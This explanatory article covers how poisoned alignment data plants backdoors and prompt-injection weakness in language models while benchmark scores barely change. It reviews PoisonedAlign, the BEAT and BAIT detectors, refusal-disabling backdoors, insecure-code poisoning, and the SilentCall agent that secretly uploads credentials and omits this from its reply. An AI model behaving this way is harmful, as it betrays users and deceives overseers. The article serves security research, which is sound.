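# Why capability benchmarks can miss security weaknesses planted during the alignment training of language models

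## What is being tampered with, and what do benchmarks measure?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers usually build one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to continue passages from the web, books and program code. It gains a great deal of knowledge this way but is still a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question by writing more questions. The second phase, alignment training, teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and many of them come from people the developer has never met.

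An attacker who can add chosen examples to a model's alignment training data can make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Security researchers call this poisoning. Developers and their customers judge models largely by scores on fixed sets of questions, and poisoning can leave those scores almost unchanged. For example, in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made several models more likely to obey instructions hidden in the text they read, while accuracy on three standard tests barely changed.

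### The data of alignment training

Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each training example pairs a prompt with a response the developer wants. The prompt might be "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue", and the response would be a correct two-sentence explanation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that response more likely after that prompt. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns general habits, such as keeping to a requested length or declining to help with a burglary, and applies them to prompts that were not in the data.

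Preference training normally follows SFT, as *Value Drifts* (2025) describes. Each preference example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Suppose the prompt is "My train never came. How do I ask for a refund?" The preferred response lists the steps and offers a draft letter. The rejected one mentions that the railway has a website. Traditionally, people choose which response is better. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes annotators comparing or ranking candidate answers for coherence, relevance and clarity.

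Developers train on such choices in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, and training pushes it towards those with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A poisoned preference therefore acts on the language model directly in DPO and through the reward model in RLHF.

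*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models with openly published training data. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million SFT examples, then with DPO on 200,000 prompts, then with reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 more. The DPO data can only loosely be called human preferences, because the developers took most preferred answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family, assuming the large model's answer would be better.

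### How poisoned examples get in

Nobody reads every example in a dataset of two million. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) already pointed out that pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF all draw on partly untrusted sources, either the internet or crowd workers. Shao and colleagues describe three ways an attacker might use this. The attacker can publish a dataset on a sharing site such as Hugging Face and wait for developers to use it, or take a job as an annotator and submit poisoned examples. The attacker can also use a chatbot whose owner trains on user feedback. When the service shows two answers and asks which is better, the attacker picks the one that serves the attack, and can then request new answers and repeat the process.

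The Olmo 3 recipe shows how open these routes are and how ordinary processing can narrow them. Its SFT data include about 83,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of users' conversations with chatbots. The developers kept these prompts but had another model write new responses. This step would remove an attacker's answers but not his prompts, and it requires the developer to trust the model that wrote the replacements. The recipe also filters out examples with defects such as unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or excessive repetition, but a carefully made poisoned example could have none of these defects.

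An attacker can also design poisoned data to raise a model's score on a public test, so developers who select data by score may choose it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built such datasets in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. At poison rates of 2 to 10 percent, scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model family and scenario, and the planted behaviour appeared in 82 to 100 percent of the held-out cases meant to trigger it. The researchers used small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on data for one task at a time, so the results don't establish what would happen if such a dataset were part of a mixture of millions of examples.

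Many organisations download finished models whose training they did not witness. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) accordingly lists not only outsiders who tamper with data but also insiders, people who supply a malicious update or adapter (a small set of add-on weights), and people who alter the model files on their way to the user. A publisher who controls the whole training can add poisoned data directly, choose how much to use, test the model, and retrain it until the scores look right, whereas an annotator contributes a few examples and rarely gets to test the result.

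An honest developer who aligns someone else's pretrained model may still inherit a fault. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises an American research programme on planted behaviour, describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of a model's pretraining data. The effect persisted through SFT and DPO for three of the four attack goals they tested.

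### Backdoors and general weakening

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger, which may be a word, a topic or a date. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence. The poison taught a model that sorted short texts by sentiment to label texts on that topic as negative, whatever their real tone. A tester whose sample contained no such texts would not have seen this behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the refusal examples used in SFT produced the attacker's behaviour on over 90 percent of prompts with the trigger and on almost none without it.

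*Foundational Challenges* describes 2023 experiments by Rando and Tramèr in which RLHF resisted poisoning better than instruction tuning did. When an attack on RLHF succeeded, however, it created a universal backdoor, a single trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests of any kind. DPO may be less resistant than RLHF; the TrojAI report cites later work that found it surprisingly easy to poison.

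General weakening is a planted fault that makes a model more vulnerable to a whole class of ordinary attacks, without needing a secret trigger. For example, a shop might use a model to summarise customer reviews, and one reviewer might write in his review that the summary should tell people to buy elsewhere. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the model reads to make it drop its user's task and do the attacker's. A sound model would usually summarise that review along with the rest, but a weakened one is more likely to obey it. Anyone who knows how to use prompt injection can exploit this weakness, including people who had no part in the poisoning.

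Backdoored behaviour may be obvious once it appears, but an examiner has to find the trigger first. Anyone who tries the right ordinary attack can expose a general weakening, but it is hard to recognise as tampering because many honestly trained models also fall for prompt injection fairly often. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Shao and colleagues note that the general pattern of a prompt injection works as a kind of trigger in their poisoned models. Their attack still counts as general weakening because the pattern takes many forms and none of them is secret.

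### What a benchmark score records

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to score a model's knowledge, reasoning or coding. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. An invented example in its style is "Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver, (B) pancreas, (C) kidney, (D) spleen." GPQA uses the same format for graduate-level science questions, written so that a web search helps little. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, similar to "Mia buys three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away seven. How many does she have left?"

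A scoring program extracts the letter or the final number from the model's response, compares it with the answer key, and reports the share of correct answers. In the Olmo 3 evaluation, the software discards the model's visible reasoning before it looks for the answer. A model that answers B and 29 gets full marks for the two items above, regardless of how it reached those answers.

Developers use these scores to make decisions during training as well as to report the result. To choose their SFT data, the Olmo 3 developers trained trial models on a base set of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 from one candidate source, and compared the scores. Adding one synthetic dataset raised MMLU from 52.4 to 66.5 and the average over nine tests from 39.2 to 47.3. The developers used the same suite to help choose training settings and decide which version to keep, although they also asked the candidates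 informal questions and read the answers. People who download models rely on the published averages to shortlist them, and Wu and colleagues observe that the wider community treats high scores as a proxy for model quality.

A safety benchmark, such as TruthfulQA or XSTest, is a fixed set of questions used to score a model's truthfulness, bias or refusal. A program can seldom score refusal by checking a multiple-choice answer, so a second language model often acts as judge. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent models harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, had a judge model label each response safe or unsafe, and reported the unsafe share. They warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. A safety score from a judge model therefore depends on the judge as well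 as the model being tested, unlike a score based on an answer key.

### Measuring what the poison did

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, researchers report the rate with and without the trigger. For a general weakening, the rate is already above zero before the poisoning, so only the increase counts as an effect of the poisoning.

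The poison rate is the size of the poisoned set relative to the training data, but researchers use different denominators. Shao and colleagues added 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and called this 10 percent, though the poison made up 9.1 percent of the combined data. Wu and colleagues replaced examples within a dataset and divided by the size of the whole dataset. The 2 percent in *Sequential Data Poisoning* is a share of the refusal examples alone, so the same poisoned examples would make up a smaller share of any training set that also contained other data.

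A measured change means little without a clean control: a model trained by the same recipe on the same data without the poisoned examples. The tempting alternative is to compare the poisoned model with the model as it stood before alignment training. That comparison charges the poison with everything the training did, and ordinary training does a good deal. These are the scores that *Olmo 3* gives for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage:

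| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| Safety average | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Other post-training recipes change benchmark scores more. The model in *EngGPT2* (2026) rose from 66.8 to 75.5 on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, during post-training. If poisoning had lowered the final score by two points, a before-and-after comparison would still have shown a gain of 6.7 points.

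Safety scores also change during ordinary training, sometimes for the worse. On AILuminate, Latif and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 35.4 percent for the pretrained Olmo 3 model, 4.8 percent after SFT in the branch for ordinary chat, and 9.8 percent at the end of that branch. The rate roughly doubled after SFT, although the published recipe involved no deliberate poisoning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a case in which fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K's arithmetic problems damaged its safety training, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that the choice of harmless examples affects the amount of damage. A fall in a safety score is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The control also has to run under the same settings, because settings alone can change the score. When Latif and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning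 in a small Qwen3 model, without changing its weights, the unsafe rate rose from 31.7 to 40.8 percent.

Attack success should also be compared with that of a cleanly trained model. In one of Shao and colleagues' test cases, the user wants hate speech detected and the injected instruction demands a different task. Attack success was 0.20 before alignment training, 0.39 after clean training and 0.49 after poisoned training. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full rise of 0.29 to the poison, but clean training alone accounts for 0.19 of it. The remaining 0.10 is based on about 100 trials per model and could be chance. When the user's task was spam detection, clean training lowered attack success from 0.15 to 0.02, while poisoned training raised it to 0.58. In this case a before-and-after comparison understates the poison's effect as 0.43 instead of 0.56, a difference between poisoned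 and clean training that is far too large to be chance.

Not every experiment uses such a control. For two of their three tasks, Wu and colleagues compare the poisoned model with the same model before fine-tuning. This comparison suits their question, which is whether a developer would see a gain and adopt the data, but it cannot separate the effect of the poison from the effect of the fine-tuning. Someone who has only downloaded a model is in a worse position than either group of researchers, because training a clean control would require the recipe, the data, and knowledge of which examples to leave out.

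## What happened to the scores when alignment data was poisoned to favour prompt injection?

Shao and colleagues call their attack PoisonedAlign. They first posted the study in October 2024 under the title *Making LLMs Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Poisoning Alignment*, and a revised version appeared in 2025 at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. The study measures how much more often prompt injection works after poisoned training and how far the benchmark scores move.

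### The experiment

The researchers took five models that their makers had already aligned and gave each a further, short round of alignment training. Four have published weights and 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8b-Instruct from Meta, Gemma-7b-it from Google, and Falcon-7b-instruct from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. The fifth is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public.

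For that round, the researchers used two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF with about 169,000 examples and ORCA-DPO with about 12,900, and drew a random sample of 1,000 from each to save computation. They trained a clean control on the 1,000 examples alone and the poisoned model on the same 1,000 plus 100 poisoned ones. The main results use DPO.

The poisoned examples teach a model to ignore the original instruction and follow another one embedded in the accompanying text. The researchers built these examples independently of the test tasks, so the model had to apply the behaviour to instructions it had not seen in training. The attack also worked when the poisoned examples were made from a different dataset than the developer's, so an attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the training set.

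The tests used seven ordinary language tasks: spotting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging sentiment, detecting spam, and summarising. Each served as both the user's task and the attacker's, which gives 49 pairs. With 100 trials per pair, every model faced 4,900 attacks.

The five forms of injection differ in what the attacker puts between the user's text and the planted instruction: nothing, a line break, a demand to ignore what came before, a false sign that the first task is finished, or a combination of these. In an earlier comparison, the combined form, called Combined Attack, was the most effective. The main results use it in both the poisoned examples and the tests.

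### A strict and a loose measure of success

Suppose a model gives the response *a* to a prompt that contains an injection, and *r* is the correct answer to the attacker's task. Let M(*a*, *r*) be 1 if the response matches the correct answer and 0 if it does not. For summaries and grammar corrections, M is a similarity score between 0 and 1. The loose measure is the average of M over *n* trials:

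loose success = (1/*n*) Σ M(*a*, *r*)

This counts an attack as successful whether or not the model also did what the user asked. The strict measure multiplies each term by a second factor, G(*a*):

strict success = (1/*n*) Σ M(*a*, *r*) × G(*a*)

If the user's task is classification, G is 0 when the response contains any of the possible labels, right or wrong, and 1 when it contains none. If the task is summarization or grammar correction, G is 1 minus the response's similarity to the correct result. An attack therefore scores highly on the strict measure only if the model does the attacker's task and neglects the user's.

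Poisoning can greatly raise the strict score while barely changing the loose one. In one pair of tasks, the user asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the injected instruction asks for the sentiment of a text. After clean training on HH-RLHF, Llama-3 scored 0.91 on the loose measure and 0.02 on the strict one, because it usually answered both questions. After poisoned training, it scored 0.94 on both, because it usually answered only the attacker's question.

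Which measure matters more depends on how people use the model. If a person reads the output, seeing answers to both the user's question and the injected one may reveal that something is wrong. If a program acts on the injected instruction, for instance by sending messages, it does the damage even if it also completes the user's task, so the loose measure matters more.

Both numbers give credit only for correct answers, so the model probably followed injected instructions more often than the averages suggest. When the injected task was to spot duplicate sentences, poisoned Llama-3 scored between 0.48 and 0.59 on the strict measure. A model that always followed the instruction but guessed between the two labels would score about 0.5. When the injected task was to write a summary, the same model never scored above 0.31, because even a reasonable summary shares only some of its words with the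 reference.

The averages also include seven pairs in which the user and the attacker want the same kind of task done on different texts. For the five classification tasks among these, the strict formula as printed would give zero, since any answer to the attacker is also a possible answer to the user, but the study's tables give the loose value instead. In Llama-3's HH-RLHF results, the average score for these seven pairs rose only from 0.66 to 0.71, while the average for the other 42 rose from 0.35 to 0.66.

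### Attack success

The first table shows average success over all 49 pairs for the four open models. The rises are taken directly from the study, and the two columns of levels are averages of its results for the individual pairs. Because of rounding, a rise can differ by 0.01 from the difference between the levels shown.

| Model | Strict success after clean training, HH-RLHF | Strict success after poisoned training, HH-RLHF | Strict rise, HH-RLHF | Loose rise, HH-RLHF | Strict rise, ORCA-DPO | Loose rise, ORCA-DPO |
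|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Falcon | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Prompt injection succeeded more often against every model, on both datasets and by both measures. Llama-3's strict average was 0.39 both before the extra training and after extra training on clean data, so the poisoned data caused the rise to 0.66.

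The rise is smaller on the loose measure. With HH-RLHF, clean Llama-3 already scored 0.55, meaning it carried out injected instructions more than half the time. Poisoning raised that score to 0.67. It also nearly eliminated answers that served both the user and the attacker, which is why the poisoned model's strict and loose averages are almost the same.

Poisoned Llama-2 scored 0.39 on the strict measure, the same as clean Llama-3. A tester who had only the poisoned Llama-2 and compared it with another company's clean model would have found nothing unusual. The fault shows up only in a comparison with a Llama-2 that had the same training without the poisoned data.

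Llama-2 and Falcon changed much less than the other two models. Shao and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 and Gemma are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, citing their higher benchmark scores. This is plausible, since the attack works by getting a model to follow an instruction. But four models are too few to establish the link, and they differ in many other ways.

### Benchmark scores

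The second table shows percent accuracy, first after clean training and then after poisoned training. The study does not name the alignment dataset used for these scores.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 63.4, then 63.6 | 29.7, then 30.6 | 76.6, then 75.3 |
| Gemma | 50.8, then 51.0 | 20.9, then 20.2 | 30.3, then 30.1 |
| Llama-2 | 46.2, then 46.4 | 16.1, then 17.2 | 22.7, then 23.2 |
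| Falcon | 26.4, then 25.9 | 12.1, then 14.8 | 3.3, then 3.7 |

A developer comparing the two versions of Llama-3 would have seen gains of 0.2 points on MMLU and 0.9 on GPQA, and a loss of 1.3 on GSM8K. None of these changes would stand out among those that training on unpoisoned data produces.

Eight of the twelve scores were higher with poisoning and four were lower. Shao and colleagues write that the gap stays within 2 percent in most cases, which is true of eleven of the twelve. The exception is Falcon on GPQA, where the poisoned model scored 2.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of a few hundred questions. Gemma's GPQA score fell by 0.7 points with poisoning. The table gives no reason to think that poisoning helps or harms a model's performance on science questions.

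Some of these comparisons are not very informative. GPQA questions have four answer choices, so random guessing should score about 25 percent, but three of the four models scored below that even after clean training. They may have given many answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Falcon was also close to guessing on MMLU and solved almost none of the arithmetic problems. A model that scores this low after clean training could not have shown a decline on these tests, even if the poisoning had harmed its abilities.

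The case therefore rests mainly on Llama-3, with support from the MMLU scores of Gemma and Llama-2. Llama-3 scored well above guessing on MMLU and GSM8K, so poisoning could have lowered its scores. Both scores barely moved, while its strict attack success rose by 0.27.

### Supervised fine-tuning and GPT-4o mini

The researchers could not run DPO on GPT-4o mini, so they trained it with Microsoft Azure's supervised fine-tuning service, using only the prompts and preferred responses. They also trained Llama-3 with supervised fine-tuning. Both models became considerably more vulnerable on both datasets, by both the strict and the loose measure. An attacker can therefore plant the weakness through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, including in a commercial model through the training service sold to customers.

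The study doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini's capability scores also stayed level, because its benchmark table covers only the four open models.

### Variations on the attack

Adding more poisoned data made Llama-3 more vulnerable until the poisoned set reached about 10 percent of the size of the clean set, after which the effect levelled off. Training with a very small learning rate, which changes the weights less at each step, weakened the attack. Temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, made little difference.

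Most of these trials used a single default pair, in which the user wants hate speech detected and the attacker wants duplicate sentences spotted. Unfortunately, this is the hate-speech case in which the gap of 0.10 between clean and poisoned training could be chance. The study's appendix reports similar patterns for several of the variations with other pairs, and those results deserve more weight than the ones from the default pair.

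Shao and colleagues also found that poisoned data made with Combined Attack makes the four simpler forms of injection more effective, which fits their explanation that the model learns a general readiness to follow injected prompts. This is the evidence that PoisonedAlign weakens a model against a whole class of attacks rather than only teaching it one phrase. However, the test covered one model and two pairs of tasks, so it shows that the weakness can spread to other forms of injection but not how reliably.

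### BEAT: watching for lost refusals

The first version of the study tested no defences. The AISec version adds two backdoor detectors, BEAT and BAIT.

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a method for detecting backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. Such a backdoor is hard to recognise from the model's harmful outputs because they differ with every request. Refusals are much more uniform, so BEAT checks whether they disappear.

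The defender keeps a harmful request, the probe, that the model reliably refuses. When a user's input arrives, BEAT sends the probe to the model several times alone and several times with the input attached. It converts the first few words of each response into a list of numbers representing their meaning and calculates the distance between the two sets of responses. If the input contains the trigger, the model stops refusing the probe and the distance grows. BEAT flags the input when the distance passes a threshold. The method needs only black-box access to the model.

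BEAT detected the backdoors it was designed for extremely well, with an average AUROC above 99.6 percent. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Yi and colleagues tested eight attacks, three planted during SFT and five during RLHF, on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo.

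When tested against PoisonedAlign, BEAT recognised inputs containing Combined Attack well and the other forms of injection poorly. But it also flagged the Combined Attack inputs on the unpoisoned model, so it was reacting to the injected text, and its detections did not show whether anyone had tampered with the training.

The likely reason is that Combined Attack includes an instruction to disregard everything before it. When this is attached to a probe, the model disregards the probe and so no longer refuses. Injections without such wording would more often leave the refusal in place. Yi and colleagues' tests show a similar sensitivity to wording. BEAT also detected jailbreaks, prompts written to talk a model out of its refusals, with an average AUROC above 96 percent, although jailbreaks need no planted trigger. BEAT is therefore a useful filter for incoming text, but it is poorly suited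 to testing for poisoned alignment data, because it detects lost refusals and PoisonedAlign does not teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

### BAIT: searching for a fixed output

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, examines the model itself, without waiting for an attacker's input. It starts from a common kind of backdoor in which the trigger always produces the same text, such as a slogan or a malicious link. Searching for that text directly is hopeless, because a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text it writes with) has 32,000⁷ possible outputs that are seven tokens long.

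BAIT avoids this search by using a side effect of the poisoning. Training repeats the attacker's text so often that each token in it strongly predicts the next. If a tester supplies the first token after an ordinary prompt, the backdoored model tends to complete the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to about 20 harmless prompts and looks for a continuation that stays the same across prompts. The defender needs the model's probabilities for each token, but not access to its weights.

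The resulting score, between 0 and 1, is the average probability of each token in the suspected text given the tokens before it. The evaluation in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* treats a model as backdoored when this score exceeds 0.9. Shen and colleagues tested 153 models and obtained an average AUROC of 0.98, against 0.61 for the older methods they adapted for comparison.

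On the models from the PoisonedAlign study, BAIT gave clean and poisoned versions nearly equal scores, all above the alarm threshold. It would therefore have flagged every poisoned model but also every clean control, a false-positive rate of 100 percent on these models. A higher threshold would not have helped because the two groups' scores were so close.

The poisoned models did not stand out because PoisonedAlign has no fixed output. The model may produce a sentiment label for one injected instruction and a summary for the next, so no single text recurs in the training data and has its words become tightly linked. Shen and colleagues say they focus mainly on backdoors with one universal target text. Searching for a secret trigger would work no better, because the poisoned model responds to many ordinary forms of injection and needs no particular phrase.

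The high scores of the clean models are harder to explain. Clean models may also have learned stock passages that they complete almost automatically once begun. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that write code, where BAIT raises false alarms and misses real backdoors, and attributes it to the rigid structure of code. It is only a guess that stock passages caused the false alarms on Llama-3 and other clean models.

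Running the injections themselves on a poisoned model and its clean control did expose the poisoning. Shao and colleagues needed about 0.6 hours on a graphics processor to run all 49 pairs on one model, and an auditor who only wants to see the gap between the poisoned and clean models could use far fewer prompts.

### How far the results reach

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the four with benchmark scores are small. The alignment sets are even smaller relative to real ones. Ten percent of 1,000 examples is 100, but ten percent of Olmo 3's 2.27 million SFT examples would be 227,000, far more than a single annotator could contribute. The study does not establish whether an attacker would need to poison the same proportion of a larger set or only the same number of examples. The models were also poisoned in a short final round of training, with no later clean training that might have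 weakened the effect.

The main results come from one training run per condition. The researchers repeated some tests and found almost no variation, but they only regenerated the answers, so we don't know how much a second training run would differ. The clean controls offer a rough check. Their strict averages after training on HH-RLHF and on ORCA-DPO were 0.28 and 0.29 for Llama-2, 0.39 and 0.37 for Llama-3, and 0.22 and 0.21 for Gemma. Changing the whole dataset moved the average by no more than 0.02, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain rises of 0.08 to 0.33.

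Falcon's scores are less stable. When the injected task was grammar correction, its clean controls averaged 0.22 with one dataset and 0.39 with the other, so its 0.06 rise on ORCA-DPO is the least reliable result in the study.

Shao and colleagues did not test any defence made specifically for prompt injection. *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) describes two. StruQ uses a fixed format to separate the user's instruction from the data, and trains the model to follow only the instruction. SecAlign uses preference training in which the preferred response follows the user and the rejected one follows the injection. PoisonedAlign trains the model to do the reverse, so applying SecAlign afterwards might undo the poisoning. However, *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense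 Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues) reports that prompt injection supported by a planted backdoor can overcome defences of this general kind.

No independent replication of PoisonedAlign on newer models appears to have been published. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, re-testing other poisoning attacks on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A backdoor that steers answers when its trigger appears worked in 64 to 72 percent of cases. An attack without a trigger, meant to insert chosen content into answers generally, succeeded in only 4 to 7.4 percent at a poison rate of 10 percent. Neither attack became steadily stronger or weaker with model size.

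An earlier claim that certain backdoors survive further alignment training rested on experiments with Llama-2-7B-Chat alone. When the same re-tests covered other models, the outcome depended on the model family and on how well aligned the model was at the start. Shao and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for models beyond the five they tested. All eight comparisons showed a rise, which supports their expectation about the direction of the effect, but the size of the rise varied more than fivefold among four models with nearly equal parameter counts.

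## Do benchmarks miss other planted faults, and do safety benchmarks do better?

The PoisonedAlign results cover one kind of fault and three capability benchmarks. Other researchers have planted different faults, including backdoors that switch off refusals, a preference for insecure code, and the secret uploading of a user's credentials by an agent. Where they compared a faulty model with a clean control, average capability scores hardly differed, although scores on single tests sometimes differed a good deal. The evidence conflicts on whether safety benchmarks reveal planted faults, though they seem a more natural place to look.

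### Backdoors that switch off refusals

Rando and Tramèr planted their universal backdoor in 2023 by poisoning human feedback. Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, planted a similar backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training data paired harmful requests with answers when the trigger was present and with refusals when it was absent, and also included ordinary conversations. The refusals help hide the backdoor by teaching the model to behave well whenever the trigger is missing. With a long sentence as the trigger, the three models complied with 96 to 99 percent of 300 harmful test requests.

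The researchers tested general ability with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to open-ended requests from 1 to 10. Scores fell from 6.27 to 5.68 for the smaller Llama model, from 6.65 to 6.05 for the larger one, and from 8.43 to 7.98 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cao and colleagues describe their MMLU results as consistent with these scores.

The loss of 5 to 9 percent may not be due to the backdoor, because the study compared each model with itself before fine-tuning and had no control fine-tuned on clean data. Another part of the study suggests that fine-tuning itself was at least partly responsible. To see whether a defender could remove the backdoor, the researchers trained the Llama models again on refusals and ordinary conversations, with no poisoned examples. After the longest of these retraining runs, which was still short, the larger Llama model had lost another 1.07 points on MT-Bench,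 nearly twice its loss from the backdoor training.

### Faults planted through preference data

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared how readily 21 models pick up a backdoor during preference training in *PoisonBench*. One attack makes a model mention a chosen name, such as a car maker or a politician, when the trigger is present. The other lowers one quality of the model's answers, such as truthfulness or helpfulness. The researchers poisoned 3 percent of one preference dataset for the first attack and 5 percent of another for the second. They used DPO for the main experiments and also trained a clean control for each model.

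Their measure of concealment differs from a benchmark score. For the attack that inserts a name, it is

stealthiness = 1 − |*f*(no trigger) − *f*(clean)|

Here *f*(no trigger) is how often the poisoned model mentions the name when the trigger is absent, and *f*(clean) is how often the clean control mentions it. Attack success is how often the poisoned model mentions the name when the trigger is present, minus *f*(clean).

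Qwen-1.5-14B had an average attack success of 82 points over four names and a stealthiness of 99.3 percent, so its backdoor was strong and well hidden. Yi-1.5-9B had almost the same stealthiness, but its attack success was below 1 point, so it had hardly any backdoor. Llama-2-13B's backdoor was less well hidden. Without the trigger, the model's rate of mentioning one coffee chain differed from the control's by 16 points, and with the trigger it was only 25 points above the control's.

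A high stealthiness score is therefore informative only when the attack also works. Even then, it covers a single behaviour. A model could mention the name at the normal rate and still have become worse at arithmetic, and the score would not show it.

PoisonBench assumes an attacker who can rewrite the responses in the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) assumes one who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down, as an ordinary chatbot user can. The attacker words the prompts so that the model sometimes produces a sound answer and sometimes a bad one, then votes for the bad one. The researchers simulated this feedback with 2,000 examples, 10 percent of them poisoned. Most of their experiments used KTO, a training method that learns from individual answers marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers.

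In one experiment, the bad answers were programs that connect to an online service without checking its security certificate, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. When given a secure and an insecure answer, the trained model chose the insecure one 53 percent of the time. Random choice would give about 50 percent, so this figure matters mainly because it rose from a lower starting point. The open coding tasks are better evidence, because the model wrote the insecure version in 60 percent of its solutions without being offered it as an option. This fault needs no secret trigger, and a programmer who requests such a script might notice the problem in the code.

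The score on TinyMMLU, a set of 100 questions chosen to represent the 14,042 in MMLU, stayed at about 70 percent. If the score were a plain count of correct answers, a result of 70 would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Using representative questions and asking the same ones before and after training makes the comparison more precise, but a real loss of three or four points could still go unnoticed.

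The levels also differ between experiments on what appears to be the same model, from around 60 percent when the attack taught facts about an invented animal, to 63 percent when the attacker could write training examples directly, to about 70 percent in the code experiment. Hillel and colleagues' test can rule out a collapse in general ability, but it was too small to rule out modest damage.

Whether the planted fault appeared depended on the form of the question. When the poisoned data concerned the invented animal, the model chose the false statement in up to 65 percent of two-answer questions, compared with 5 percent before. In open questions, it mostly went back to what it had known before, unless the amount of poisoned data was very large. An auditor who asked only open questions could have missed this fault even when asking about the right topic. DPO also produced a much weaker effect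 than KTO, at 11 percent in two-answer questions and 5 percent in open ones.

### An agent with a hidden tool call

The faults described so far appear in the text a model writes. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a fault in the actions of an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands, known as tool calls, to other software.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on conversations in which an agent does software work. Each conversation appears twice in the training data. In the clean copy, the date given to the model is earlier than a chosen year, and the agent does only what the user asked. In the poisoned copy, the date falls in that year, and the agent also issues a command that sends the user's credentials to an attacker. The written reply is identical in both copies, so the model learns to leave the extra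 command out of its reply.

Each model had three poisoned versions, one trained with SFT alone and two with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. With the trigger, all six issued the hidden command in at least 99.6 percent of 1,000 test requests. Without it, they did so in at most 0.6 percent. When they always chose the most likely next token, none of their replies mentioned the command. The original model, given the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90 percent of its replies.

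A customer who tested such an agent on its intended work would probably have been pleased. In ordinary conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with poisoned SFT issued the command the user wanted 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent for the original model and 87.5 percent for the clean control.

The researchers then ran 18 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. For the larger model, the original averaged 55.5, the clean control 56.0, and the three poisoned versions between 55.4 and 56.1. For the smaller model, the original averaged 52.1 and the poisoned versions between 45.5 and 46.2. Anyone with the original and a poisoned version could have measured this drop of about 6 points, but clean fine-tuning caused a slightly larger one. The clean control averaged 44.9, which is 7.2 points below the original.

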